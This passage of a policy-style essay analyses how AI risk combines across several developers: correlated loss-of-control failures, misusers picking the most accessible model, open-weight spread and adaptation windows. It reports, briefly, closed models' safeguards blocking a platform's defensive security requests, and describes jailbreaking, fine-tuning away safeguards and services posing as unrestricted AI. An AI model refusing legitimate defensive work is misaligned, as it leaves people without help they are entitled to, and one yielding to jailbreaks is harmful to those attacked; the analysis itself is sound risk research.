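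The other developers can still matter by making the first one hurry. The commenter admitted that the calculation left out coordination between developers and the greater chance that one defects when there are more of them. The critic pointed out that more developers mean fiercer competition, which may encourage risk-taking. In the middle row, if a third competitor's arrival raised the chance of misalignment from 1% to 2%, the total would double to 1.98%, even though the third developer's own model added almost nothing.

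The critic also argued that because the developers all use similar technology, their chances of failure are closer to one shared coin toss than to separate ones. This is the common-cause argument again, and like the commenter's argument it lowers the total risk. Here, later developers add little because their models would probably behave as the earlier ones did, rather than because the first developer has already settled the outcome, as the commenter argued.

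The result of the thought experiment depends on the winner's power to stop every other developer. Without that power, each developer separately has a 72% chance of ending the world, and the chance that at least one of three does so is 97.8%. The middle row changes proportionally more, from 0.99% to 2.4%. Stopping every rival in every country, permanently and before any of them catches up, would be hard for one company, even one with an aligned superintelligence. If a misaligned system did great damage without killing everyone, the other developers would also remain in business, and their systems could still fail.

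A developer can add little to the total risk even when that total is high. In the commenter's scenario, a developer that reported only the risk it added beyond the other two would report 2.88 percentage points, while the chance of doom would be 89%. GovAI gives a legal parallel in which a worker spends his career in five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company can truthfully say that protecting him would have made no difference, because exposure at the other four mines would still have killed him. Courts in some jurisdictions hold all five companies liable.

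### Risk over time

Risk can also build up over years, even if the other models add nothing. Suppose all the models fail in the same futures, so the total risk is 1% a year (again an invented figure) however many models there are. Over ten years the risk is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, almost the 10% you get by adding the yearly risks. Over twenty years it is 18%.

Other industries set risk limits per unit of exposure. Koessler and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear regulator regards a risk of death to a member of the public as broadly acceptable if it is below one in a million per plant per year. These limits cap a rate, so a hypothetical fleet that flew 100 million hours a year and only just met the aviation limit would have one such failure every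 ten years on average. Capability thresholds for AI models describe what a model can do and have no time component, so the same threshold applies whether the developer runs the model for a month or a decade.

The risks from different years can overlap, just as the risks from different models can. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a training method is unsafe, and that an unsafe method has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe in each year of use. The risk in the first year is 1%, as before. Over ten years it is only about 2%, because most of the danger comes early and each year without a catastrophe is evidence that the method is safe. After three such years, the chance that the method is unsafe has fallen to about 0.25%.

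Years without a catastrophe are weaker evidence of safety for AI than for a bridge or a reactor, because AI models keep changing. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that fine-tuning and new releases can change how a model makes decisions, and that an advanced system might change its own decision-making or discover unanticipated ways of failing. They conclude that the standard calculation of average time between failures is not enough. A more capable generation may also face temptations and opportunities that the last one never had, and in that case we could learn little about its risk from the earlier years. The faster models change, the closer the accumulated risk over time comes to the 9.6% calculated for separate yearly risks.

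### How alike current models are

Nobody has data on how often models from different companies would escape control together. Researchers have instead studied how the models are made and how often they make the same mistakes.

Companies build their models in similar ways. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists the transformer, the neural network design that language models share; overlapping training data, such as the public web archive Common Crawl; and similar training processes, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward the answers that human raters prefer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) adds that companies derive new models from common base models and test them on common benchmarks. It therefore treats different vendor names as weak evidence of independence and recommends measuring independence again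 whenever a model is updated.

Models also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On a separate leaderboard with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Errors were more similar between models that shared a company or an architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

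Choosing models from different developers reduces the overlap in their errors only slightly. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine developers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and measured the correlation between their errors on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that two models always fail together. On a mixed set of questions, the correlation averaged 0.53 for two models from the same developer and 0.46 for two from different developers. For two equally risky models that rarely fail, this correlation is almost equal to c. So if loss of control overlapped as much as wrong answers do, two models at 1% would give a total of about 1.5%. That assumption is very uncertain, because a correlation among common errors need not hold among rare ones.

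The way error is measured inflates some reported correlations between models. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions whose answers were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites as typical of human forecasters. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Even three forecasters with unrelated opinions would have errors with a correlation close to 1 if their forecasts all stayed near 50%.

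Software gives a cleaner test, because a program either handles an input or doesn't. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using AI coding agents from several companies. They ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected under independence. Most of the faulty programs had the same bug. To find the smallest circle containing three points, they computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

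The failures overlapped only partly. More than half of the 48 programs never failed, and majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with twelve models and 224 programming problems. Majority voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when all the programs came from one model. These results are consistent with some of the risk being shared and some being specific to each model.

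Even good data on pairs of models would not determine the probability that at least one of five fails. Chen proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often every model in a group fails at once, and the same is true of how often at least one fails. For example, suppose there are four equally likely futures. Model A fails in futures 1 and 2, and model B fails in futures 1 and 3. If model C fails in futures 2 and 3, at least one model fails in three of the four futures. If C fails in futures 1 and 4 instead, at least one model fails in all four. In both cases, each model fails in half the futures and each pair fails together in exactly one.

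Chen had 67 models answer competition maths problems. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the true rate could easily be 3% or 8%. Chen takes the excess as a sign of a common fault that pairwise comparisons miss.

All of this concerns wrong answers, and loss of control could overlap across models more or less than this evidence suggests. Ron and colleagues traced most of the coincident failures to a few hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. If alignment also has hard parts, companies with quite different methods might fail at the same ones, and the overlap would be greater than similar training alone would suggest. But unlike a wrong answer on a test, a misaligned model does harm only if its operators also fail to catch it. Operators differ in what they let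 a model access and how well they guard it.

Assessors are uncertain about each model's chance of failure as well as about how far the failures overlap. Engineers can work out how likely a power grid is to fail because they know how often its parts break and how those parts connect. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that neural networks do not divide into parts in this way, and advise estimating AI risks in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities. If an assessor knows only that each of five similar models has between a 0.1% and 1% chance of failure (an invented band), the chance that at least one fails is between 0.1% and 5%. Of that fiftyfold range, a factor of ten comes from not knowing how dangerous each model is, and a factor of five from not knowing how far their failures overlap.

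## Misuse risk and the most dangerous model within reach

The maximum rule applies to misuse because a person chooses which model to use, and someone who can use the most dangerous one doesn't need the others. Loss of control, by contrast, can start with any model.

The argument for the rule has four premises:

1. A malicious user works with one model.
2. They can find out which model would help them most.
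3. They can switch to that model at little cost.
4. They would gain nothing from using a second model as well.

If all four hold, every malicious user ends up with the same model, and the world is as dangerous as if that were the only model. Unlike addition, the rule needs no common unit of capability, because assessors only have to rank the models by how much they would help an attacker. The ranking can differ between tasks, so each kind of attack has its own maximum. For example, the best model for finding software flaws may not be the best for handling a virus.

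### Accessible capability

Misuse risk depends on accessible capability, meaning what a malicious user can get out of a model in spite of its safeguards and access limits. The most dangerous model may therefore be neither the most capable nor the least safeguarded. Suppose that model A has a capability of 10 on some invented scale, but refusals, filters and account bans leave only 3 within a malicious user's reach. Model B has a capability of 7 and open weights, so anyone can remove its safeguards and use all 7. Model C has no safeguards but a capability of only 2. Model B determines the misuse risk, although A is more capable and C is less safeguarded.

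Developers measure the two parts of accessible capability separately. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), capability evaluations show whether a model needs safeguards to block bad actors' access to dangerous capabilities, and red teaming, in which testers attack those safeguards, shows whether they are good enough. For model A, the evaluations would find the 10 and the red team would find the 3. Red teaming matters much less for an open-weight model. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos calls the safeguards on such models "effectively meaningless".

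Giving model A a single figure of 3 is a simplification, because safeguards often make a capability harder to use without removing it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) therefore measures safeguards by the time users would have to spend looking for holes in them. The developer combines that time with an estimate of how much effort novices are willing to spend, then compares the resulting risk with the risk if the model had never been released. Model A might yield 3 to someone who gives up after an evening and 8 to a group that keeps trying for months (these figures are also invented). The group would do better with A than with B, so which model sets the risk depends on who is attacking. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) similarly bases its estimate of expected harm from misuse on deployment conditions as well as capability.

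### GovAI's three conditions

GovAI's brief on marginal risk examines when a company could lower its safeguards to a competitor's level without raising the total risk of misuse. For two equally capable models, GovAI names three conditions and doubts that any of them holds.

GovAI rates awareness, the condition that bad actors know about the competitor's riskier model, as "questionable". A model's dangerous capabilities may not be public, and a terrorist might use a better-known but less capable model. GovAI also rates low switching costs as "questionable". It thinks these costs are probably low in most cases, but someone used to a closed model may find it hard to run an open one, which takes computing power and some technical skill. The third condition, no complementarities, is that a second risky model adds nothing to the first. GovAI calls this "unlikely", since models have different strengths.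 If the condition fails, so does premise 1, because anyone who gains from a second model has a reason to use both.

The result can change a good deal if only some attackers know about the most dangerous model and can run it. Suppose that 100 people want to carry out an attack that requires a capability of 5, and that model B provides 7 while model A provides less than 5. If all 100 know about B and can run it, all of them can attack, whatever A's developer does. If half of them have never heard of B or can't get it to work, and use A instead, only 50 can attack. If A's developer then loosens its safeguards until A also provides 7, the number of capable attackers doubles, but under the maximum rule the risk is unchanged because the maximum was already 7.

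The developer could make things worse by copying B's safeguards exactly. B effectively has none, so A's full 10 would become available and the maximum would rise. Matching a rival's safeguards is safe only if the two models are about equally capable, which is why GovAI limits its conditions to that case.

Even if all three conditions held, the maximum rule would leave out the effect of wider access to capable models. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) break the risk of a cyberattack into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. They built nine such risk models using estimates from experts and from language models standing in for experts. In seven of the nine, current AI raised the total risk, and no single factor accounted for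 most of the increase across them. They warn against relying on the exact numbers, but the breakdown still shows how a second model that is no better than the first can add risk. The best available model may determine the chance of success, but the number of attackers and attempts also depends on how many people have access to a capable model and how cheaply.

### What one developer's safeguards are worth

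Suppose that all four premises hold and that three models, P, Q and R, have accessible capabilities of 10, 9 and 2. These numbers are invented. "Securing" a model means reducing its accessible capability to 0.

| Who secures their model | Accessible capability of P, Q, R | Most that a misuser can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10, 9, 2 | 10 |
| P's developer only | 0, 9, 2 | 9 |
| Q's developer only | 10, 0, 2 | 10 |
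| Both | 0, 0, 2 | 2 |

If only P's developer secures its model, the total falls by 1, because misusers move to Q. Securing only Q doesn't change the total, and securing both models lowers it by 8. Under the additive rule, securing Q would lower the total by 9 whatever anyone else did.

The result depends on the gap between the most dangerous model and the next one. If the accessible capabilities were 10, 2 and 2, P's developer alone could bring the total down to 2. The result also depends on how much capability the attack takes. If it takes 8 and Q has at least that much, securing P alone does not prevent the attack.

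### Weakest links

Economists know this structure from the study of public goods, which benefit everyone regardless of who pays for them. They usually assume that the amount of a public good is the sum of people's contributions. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer analysed two alternatives: the weakest link, where the smallest contribution determines the amount, and the best shot, where the largest does. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the three cases to the reliability of computer systems and illustrates them with a city's defences. If a wall's strength depends on all the work that went into it, contributions add. If attackers will come over the wall's lowest point, the city's safety depends on the height of that point. If there are several walls, it depends on the highest one.

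Protection against misuse is a weakest-link good, meaning that the lowest contribution sets the level for everyone. Each developer's contribution is how little dangerous help its model gives, so the maximum rule for harm is equivalent to a minimum rule for safety. A weak model with no safeguards does not lower the level, because it has no dangerous help to give. AI safety also has best-shot goods, where the highest contribution sets the level. For example, if one company finds a software flaw and publishes the fix, everyone who installs it is protected from attackers trying to exploit that flaw, whichever model they use.

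Varian shows that with a summed good, whoever values it most relative to its cost does all the work while everyone else free rides. With a weakest-link good, free riding on a rival's effort doesn't work, so each party wants to match the other's effort, up to the level it would choose for itself. But many outcomes are stable, including one where nobody makes any effort because nobody else does. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the theory on people and found, as predicted, that free riding was least common with weakest-link goods and most common with best-shot goods.

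Varian also finds that if the parties act in turn and can see what the others did, they reach the best of the stable outcomes, because whoever goes first knows that the others will match its effort. He finds that making each party pay for any failure isn't enough in general, and that a court should instead set a standard of due care and hold liable only those who fall below it. This also gives everyone the same level to aim for. Without outside help, reliability can't rise above the level that suits the party with the least to gain relative to its costs. If costs vary, adding parties tends to make the system less reliable, because one of them is more likely to have very high costs.

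AI fits this model imperfectly. A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, whereas a builder can raise a low stretch of wall later. Varian also assumes that everyone gains from a system that works. But a developer bears only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe and may earn a lot from a permissive model, so it may not care to match other developers' safety efforts.

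Hirshleifer also gave a formula for cases between a sum and a weakest link. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to the earlier article, ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If every weight is 1, the weighted sum is the ordinary sum. If the smallest contribution has weight 1 and the rest have 0, it is the weakest link. If the weights fall gradually from the smallest contribution to the largest, the result is between the two, which Cornes (2007) calls a "weaker link" in *Weak Links, Good Shots*.

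Models are ranked by expected harm, starting with the most dangerous. Suppose that P, Q and R would cause 10, 9 and 2 units of expected harm, and that misusers gain something from a second and third model, so the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The total is 10 + 4.5 + 0.5 = 15, compared with 10 under the maximum rule and 21 under addition. If P is removed, Q and R each move up a rank and the total becomes 9 + 1 = 10. This reduces expected harm by 5 units, compared with 1 under the maximum rule and 10 under addition.

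No such weights can describe misusers who don't know which model is best. Their ignorance lowers the total risk below the maximum, while complementary models raise it above. In both cases, a developer's own safeguards reduce risk more than the maximum rule implies. If some misusers would otherwise stay with P or use it alongside Q, securing P does more than send everyone to Q.

### An environmental case

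The closest environmental parallel is a dyke. If ten farmers each look after a stretch of one dyke, whether the land floods depends on the lowest stretch, and a farmer who raises his own stretch above his neighbours' gains nothing. Varian cites an article by Richard Cornes on public goods of this kind, whose title begins with "Dyke maintenance". A sensible drainage board would set a minimum height for the dyke, not a total amount of earth to be shared out like a river's phosphorus budget.

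A dyke, though, is a protection against a stressor, not a stressor itself. Ordinary pollution doesn't follow the maximum rule because nothing selects among its sources. The invented river receives phosphorus from all ten factories, while a misuser can use one model and ignore the other nine. The ecologists' dominance model gives the same total as the maximum rule, but only because the stressors' victims overlap. Seawater is more like a misuser, since it presses on the whole length of the dyke and always comes over the lowest point first, but a misuser has to search for the most dangerous model and may not find it.

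### Two readings of the rule

The figures for P, Q and R can support an argument for coordination. Q's safeguards are worth nothing on their own but 7 points once P is secure, so a commitment that binds both developers is worth far more than either could achieve separately. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework similarly states, in a passage GovAI reprints, that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) offers some encouragement from economics. It finds that, for weaker-link goods, some arrangements leave the parties better off and give them reason to comply without outside enforcement.

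The same figures can also support doing less. If Q's developer won't act, P's developer bears the full burden of its safeguards but lowers the total by only 1. Several companies use similar reasoning in their rules for relaxing safeguards when a rival has weaker ones.

The premises of that reasoning are shaky, mostly in ways that make restraint more valuable. The reasoning also leaves out the time other models take to catch up. Researchers at the security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University estimate that open-weight models match closed ones on cyber tasks after 5 to 13 months, according to a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700*. If that is right, a leading developer that keeps its safeguards can hold back the newest capabilities for some months even if every other developer is careless, and defenders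 can use those months to repair their systems.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects to judging a new frontier model against every model already available, because people can already do significant harm with widely available models that lack sufficient safeguards. Each new model looks acceptable next to those and then becomes part of the comparison for the next one, so the standard can weaken over time.

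### Which models misusers choose

Malicious users mostly hadn't moved to open models as of September 2026, according to RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), a commentary from a British defence and security think tank. Most documented criminal use so far has involved closed models. One might have expected a shift to open models if malicious users always chose the model with the greatest accessible capability and open weights put everything a model can do within reach.

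This is partly because of who documents misuse. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers 832 accounts, 67.3% of which used AI to write malware. The firm points out that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that skilled attackers may go elsewhere to avoid being watched. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, avoids relying on developers by using prompt logs that Cisco's security researchers collected from attackers' own machines. But those logs came from tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, and the analysis concerns cloud-based AI, so it can't show how many attackers run models on their own computers.

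Attackers may also still find closed models worth the trouble. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes suspected Chinese hackers who pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts through one relay, and others who tried to use a script that registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them. These people could download an open model for free, but they seem to think premium models give them more, even with safeguards. This is consistent with the maximum rule. It suggests that the leading closed models' accessible capability is higher than their developers would like, and that organised groups can easily switch between closed models. For such groups, GovAI's "questionable" may be too cautious.

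Attackers may not have access to the most capable model. Anthropic contrasts Claude Mythos Preview, which it says shows where AI's hacking ability is heading, with the generally available models that attackers misuse today. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) includes suspected state-sponsored groups among those using Claude for cyber operations.

Skilled misusers compare models. The security firm Bitsight studied 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026, and Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) reports that mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek climbed sharply. Members of Chinese- and Russian-language forums rank models by how readily they comply. Jailbreaking, or getting a model to ignore its safety rules, was still the biggest topic, and talk about it grew by roughly three quarters, so interest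 in open models has not replaced interest in closed ones. These counts measure discussion, which may differ from use. One reseller listed GLM at $0.053 per million input tokens, compared with $1.12 from the official service. That discount doesn't make the most dangerous model within reach any more dangerous, but it lets a buyer afford about twenty times as many attempts.

Less skilled buyers are easily fooled. The Positive Technologies study examined the leaked source code of a "hacker AI" service of a type that costs $60 to $700. The service was an ordinary open model from the French company Mistral, with instructions to pose as an AI without restrictions. Advertised features, such as automatic scanning for ways into a network, did not exist. Kommersant reports that about 200 of the service's more than 4,000 registered users had paid. Google found that Xanthorox, another underground service,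 was marketed as an independent model but relied on jailbroken commercial ones. So the awareness condition seems to hold fairly well for experienced criminals and badly for beginners. That weakens the maximum rule for biological weapons in particular, where much of the worry is that AI could help people who lack expertise.

The evidence counts against the condition that a second model adds nothing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company increasingly found actors who appeared to use several models, including a propaganda operation, probably Russian, that had ChatGPT write prompts for other companies' video generators.

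One case comes close to testing what a single developer's refusal achieves. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that in October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. About two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's other reports mentioned teams running open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines, but OpenAI could not confirm this, and nobody outside the operation knows whether any model helped with the plan. The refusal did not stop the campaign, as the maximum rule predicts. But an operation with hundreds of staff did not need much help to post hostile memes, and most of the memes drew almost no attention.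 A refusal might matter more for an attack that only a few models could assist.

There is much less evidence on the most serious kind of misuse. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and said it had banned and reported accounts. These users chose a closed model whose developer could monitor them, at a time when the open-weight Kimi K3 was, according to its maker, near the frontier in some categories. They may not have known about the alternatives, or they may have judged Claude more useful despite its safeguards. CBS News notes that such monitoring is harder with open-weight models. If stricter refusals had only sent these people to an open-weight model, the capability available to them might have stayed about the same, and Anthropic would have had no accounts to report.

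## How the spread of models changes the risk

Each additional person who has a dangerous capability adds to the chance that somebody will use it, even if nobody ever trains a more dangerous model. The maximum rule leaves this out, because it gives the same risk whether ten people or a thousand can use the most dangerous model within reach.

Suppose that each holder has a 0.1% chance per year of causing some catastrophe, and that holders act independently. (This section's worked examples all use invented numbers.) With n holders over t years, the chance that at least one of them causes it is

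P = 1 − (1 − 0.001)^(n × t)

| Holders | Risk over one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |

The model is the same in every row, and risk accumulates with holder-years. Ten people who each hold the model for ten years therefore create as much risk as a hundred who each hold it for one. This applies the independence rule to people instead of models. Independence is more plausible here because people in different countries don't share motives the way models share a training method, but a war or a published recipe could lead several of them to act at once.

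The 0.1% is an average, and most people would never try to cause a catastrophe. Adding 990 harmless holders doesn't raise the risk. Time can also add less risk than the table suggests, as it did with the training method that might be unsafe. If each holder has a 0.2% chance of being someone who wants to cause the catastrophe, and such a person has a 50% chance of succeeding each year, the risk from ten holders over ten years is about 2% instead of 9.5%, because the harmless ones stay harmless. The risk keeps growing only if people change their minds or new people get the model.

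### Routes of spread

Publishing a model's weights makes it available to every kind of user at once. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts those users into four tiers: ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools, skilled developers who can fine-tune a model (train it further) on one machine, professional teams, and actors whose resources rival a model developer's. One professional team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it, and ordinary users can then run the unsafe version with no special skill.

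Many people who can download the largest models cannot run them. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, the files for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, take up about 1.56 terabytes. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, lists 64 or more specialised chips for running it. People without that hardware can rent access from a hosting company, but the company can watch what they do. So far fewer people can use such a model unobserved than can download it. But that number can grow for years without another release, because the files remain available while hardware gets cheaper.

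Theft of a closed model's weights may add only one new holder, who gets the model without the developer's filters or account bans. But someone able to steal from a leading AI company is probably much more likely than average to use the model for serious harm.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It requires only ordinary access to the original model, and the copier may publish the result. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese trade-press article on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reports that in July 2026 the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were doing this illicitly and hinted at sanctions. Developers treat distillation as a breach of their terms of service because lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers model weights at all. The news site The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 trails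 leading US models by a wide margin on offensive hacking. One plausible reason is that a model that refuses to write attack code gives the copy no examples to learn from. If so, a closed model's safeguards also limit what distillation can spread.

Falling training costs can spread a capability without anyone leaking or copying a model. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They attribute such falls to two trends. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computation needed for image recognition about every nine months. Together, those rates imply that the cost halves about every six and a half months, or falls roughly 160-fold in four years, which is close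 to the observed fall. There was less analysis of language models, but in 2022 the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of its 2020 training cost.

### Wider access and a moving frontier

Pilz and colleagues separate two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given level of performance as its cost falls. The performance effect is that developers can get better performance for the same budget, so those with the biggest budgets move ahead.

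Suppose that training a model with some dangerous capability costs $800 million today, which only one company can afford, and that the cost halves every year. In three years it will cost $100 million, which ten more companies can afford. By then, the first company's $800 million will buy training that would cost $6.4 billion today. The number of developers with the original capability will have risen from one to eleven, and the most dangerous model will also have become more dangerous. An assessor who tracks only one of these changes will miss part of the increase in risk.

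Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest spenders will usually discover dangerous capabilities first, and that these capabilities will then spread. Leaders have widened their lead by raising their budgets faster than others and keeping their technical advances private. They lose that lead if they publish their weights, or if performance reaches a ceiling beyond which improvement hardly matters. Some harms may have such a ceiling. If a certain level of skill is enough for an attack, the attack is available to anyone whose model reaches that level, even if the leader's model is much better.

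### How far open-weight models trail

The lag between closed and open-weight models shows roughly how long a capability stays with companies that can monitor and cut off their users. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured this lag with an index that combines many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model so far and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model has to score strictly higher than the closed one. Epoch AI thinks this may understate the lag, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies don't always release their best models.

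In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which estimated that these models trail the frontier in hacking ability by four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has narrowed on its tests. Epoch AI found that the gap on its broader index had widened slightly from an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025.

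Later figures fall in much the same range:

- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's separate index of hacking ability and found GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model, six to seven months behind.
- A Mozilla report of September 2026, which Tom's Hardware summarises, gives about 4.4 months, based on the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Mozilla advocates open models.
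- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days that open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon Ergo was 177.

These figures give the age of the closed models that today's open-weight models match, so they may understate how long a sudden jump at the frontier takes to copy. AISI saw such a jump in hacking ability in April 2026, with the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In a joint evaluation that July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found Kimi K3 well short of the leaders. CAISI (2026) reports that on average it reached step 17 of the 32-step simulated attack, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. Still, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. That success rate is enough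 for an attacker who can keep trying, at least against a network with no active defenders, like the simulated one.

Open-weight models also make attempts cheaper. AISI estimates that one long attempt at such an attack costs about $85 at list prices with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheaper model got less far, but its user could make about 70 attempts for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

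### Released weights as a persistent pollutant

Some pollutants stay in the environment for decades after the factory that released them closes. Open model weights are more persistent because nobody can recall the copies, and the copies don't decay. Copying also doesn't weaken a model the way a river dilutes a chemical, so the millionth copy is as capable as the first.

Removing the safeguards from a copy often takes little work. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning a model on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone some of the best methods for making it forget dangerous knowledge. They consider filtering hazardous material out of the training data more durable, since users can't reactivate knowledge the model never learned. Even then, a user can supply the missing information in a prompt.

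But the danger from a model can shrink over time even if the model itself does not degrade. A model that finds flaws in today's software is less useful to an attacker once people have fixed those flaws. Suppose that 100 people hold an open-weight model and each has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in the first year. If that chance stays the same, the total risk over ten years is 63%. If better defences halve it every year, the total risk over ten years is 18% and hardly rises after that. The same calculation applies to a pollutant that loses half its strength each year.

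Growth in the number of holders can cancel this improvement. If the number doubles each year while the chance per holder halves, the yearly risk stays at about 10%. The chance per holder can also go up as people learn to get more out of old models by fine-tuning them or connecting them to better tools.

### Adaptation and what a delay buys

If cheaper training will eventually spread every capability, keeping dangerous models from people who would misuse them can only work for a while. Bernardi and colleagues therefore argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that society should spend more effort on coping with the spread. By adaptation they mean reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of spread, which in the table above amounts to lowering the 0.1% without changing the number of holders. Against cyberattacks, for example, this could mean stronger deterrents,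 better-protected software and faster recovery. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, has made a similar argument and calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer".

Pilz and colleagues explain how defenders could use that period. Large developers can run their more advanced models defensively, for instance to find software vulnerabilities before others can exploit them with weaker models. Governments can require those developers to evaluate new capabilities and share what they find.

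Delaying a model's release reduces the risk mainly if defences improve during the delay. In the example of the 100 holders, if the developer releases the model a year later and defences keep improving at the same rate, each holder's annual chance starts at 0.05%, and the ten-year risk after release falls from 18% to 9.5%. A six-month delay, about the length of the measured lags, lowers it to 13%. If defenders do nothing until the model is out, the risk after release is still 18%. If no defence exists, so that each holder's chance stays at 0.1%, a one-year delay reduces the risk over a fixed ten-year period only from 63% to 59%.

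The main objection to relying on adaptation is that it may fail in some fields. Pilz and colleagues warn that fields such as biotechnology may favour the attacker so greatly that even a much better model would not help the defender enough. They want governments to respond early to dangerous capabilities in these fields and prepare ways to restrict their spread. Vaccines and stockpiles take years to prepare, but the measured lags before capabilities spread are a matter of months.

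The window also helps only if defenders can use the leading models. @IT reports that when Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-weight models, came under cyberattack, it tried to use closed frontier models, but their safeguards blocked its requests. It defended itself with an open-weight GLM model instead. Open release gives capabilities to defenders as well as attackers. Tse and colleagues list this among its benefits, but caution that defences have to improve faster than attackers gain access.

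Z.AI deliberately left a window before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then the company broadened access, and it published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. According to @IT, the gap between announcing a model and publishing its weights has been growing across the industry, but increasingly for commercial reasons. A commercial delay can still protect people if defenders have access to the model in the meantime.

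### Measuring each open release against the last

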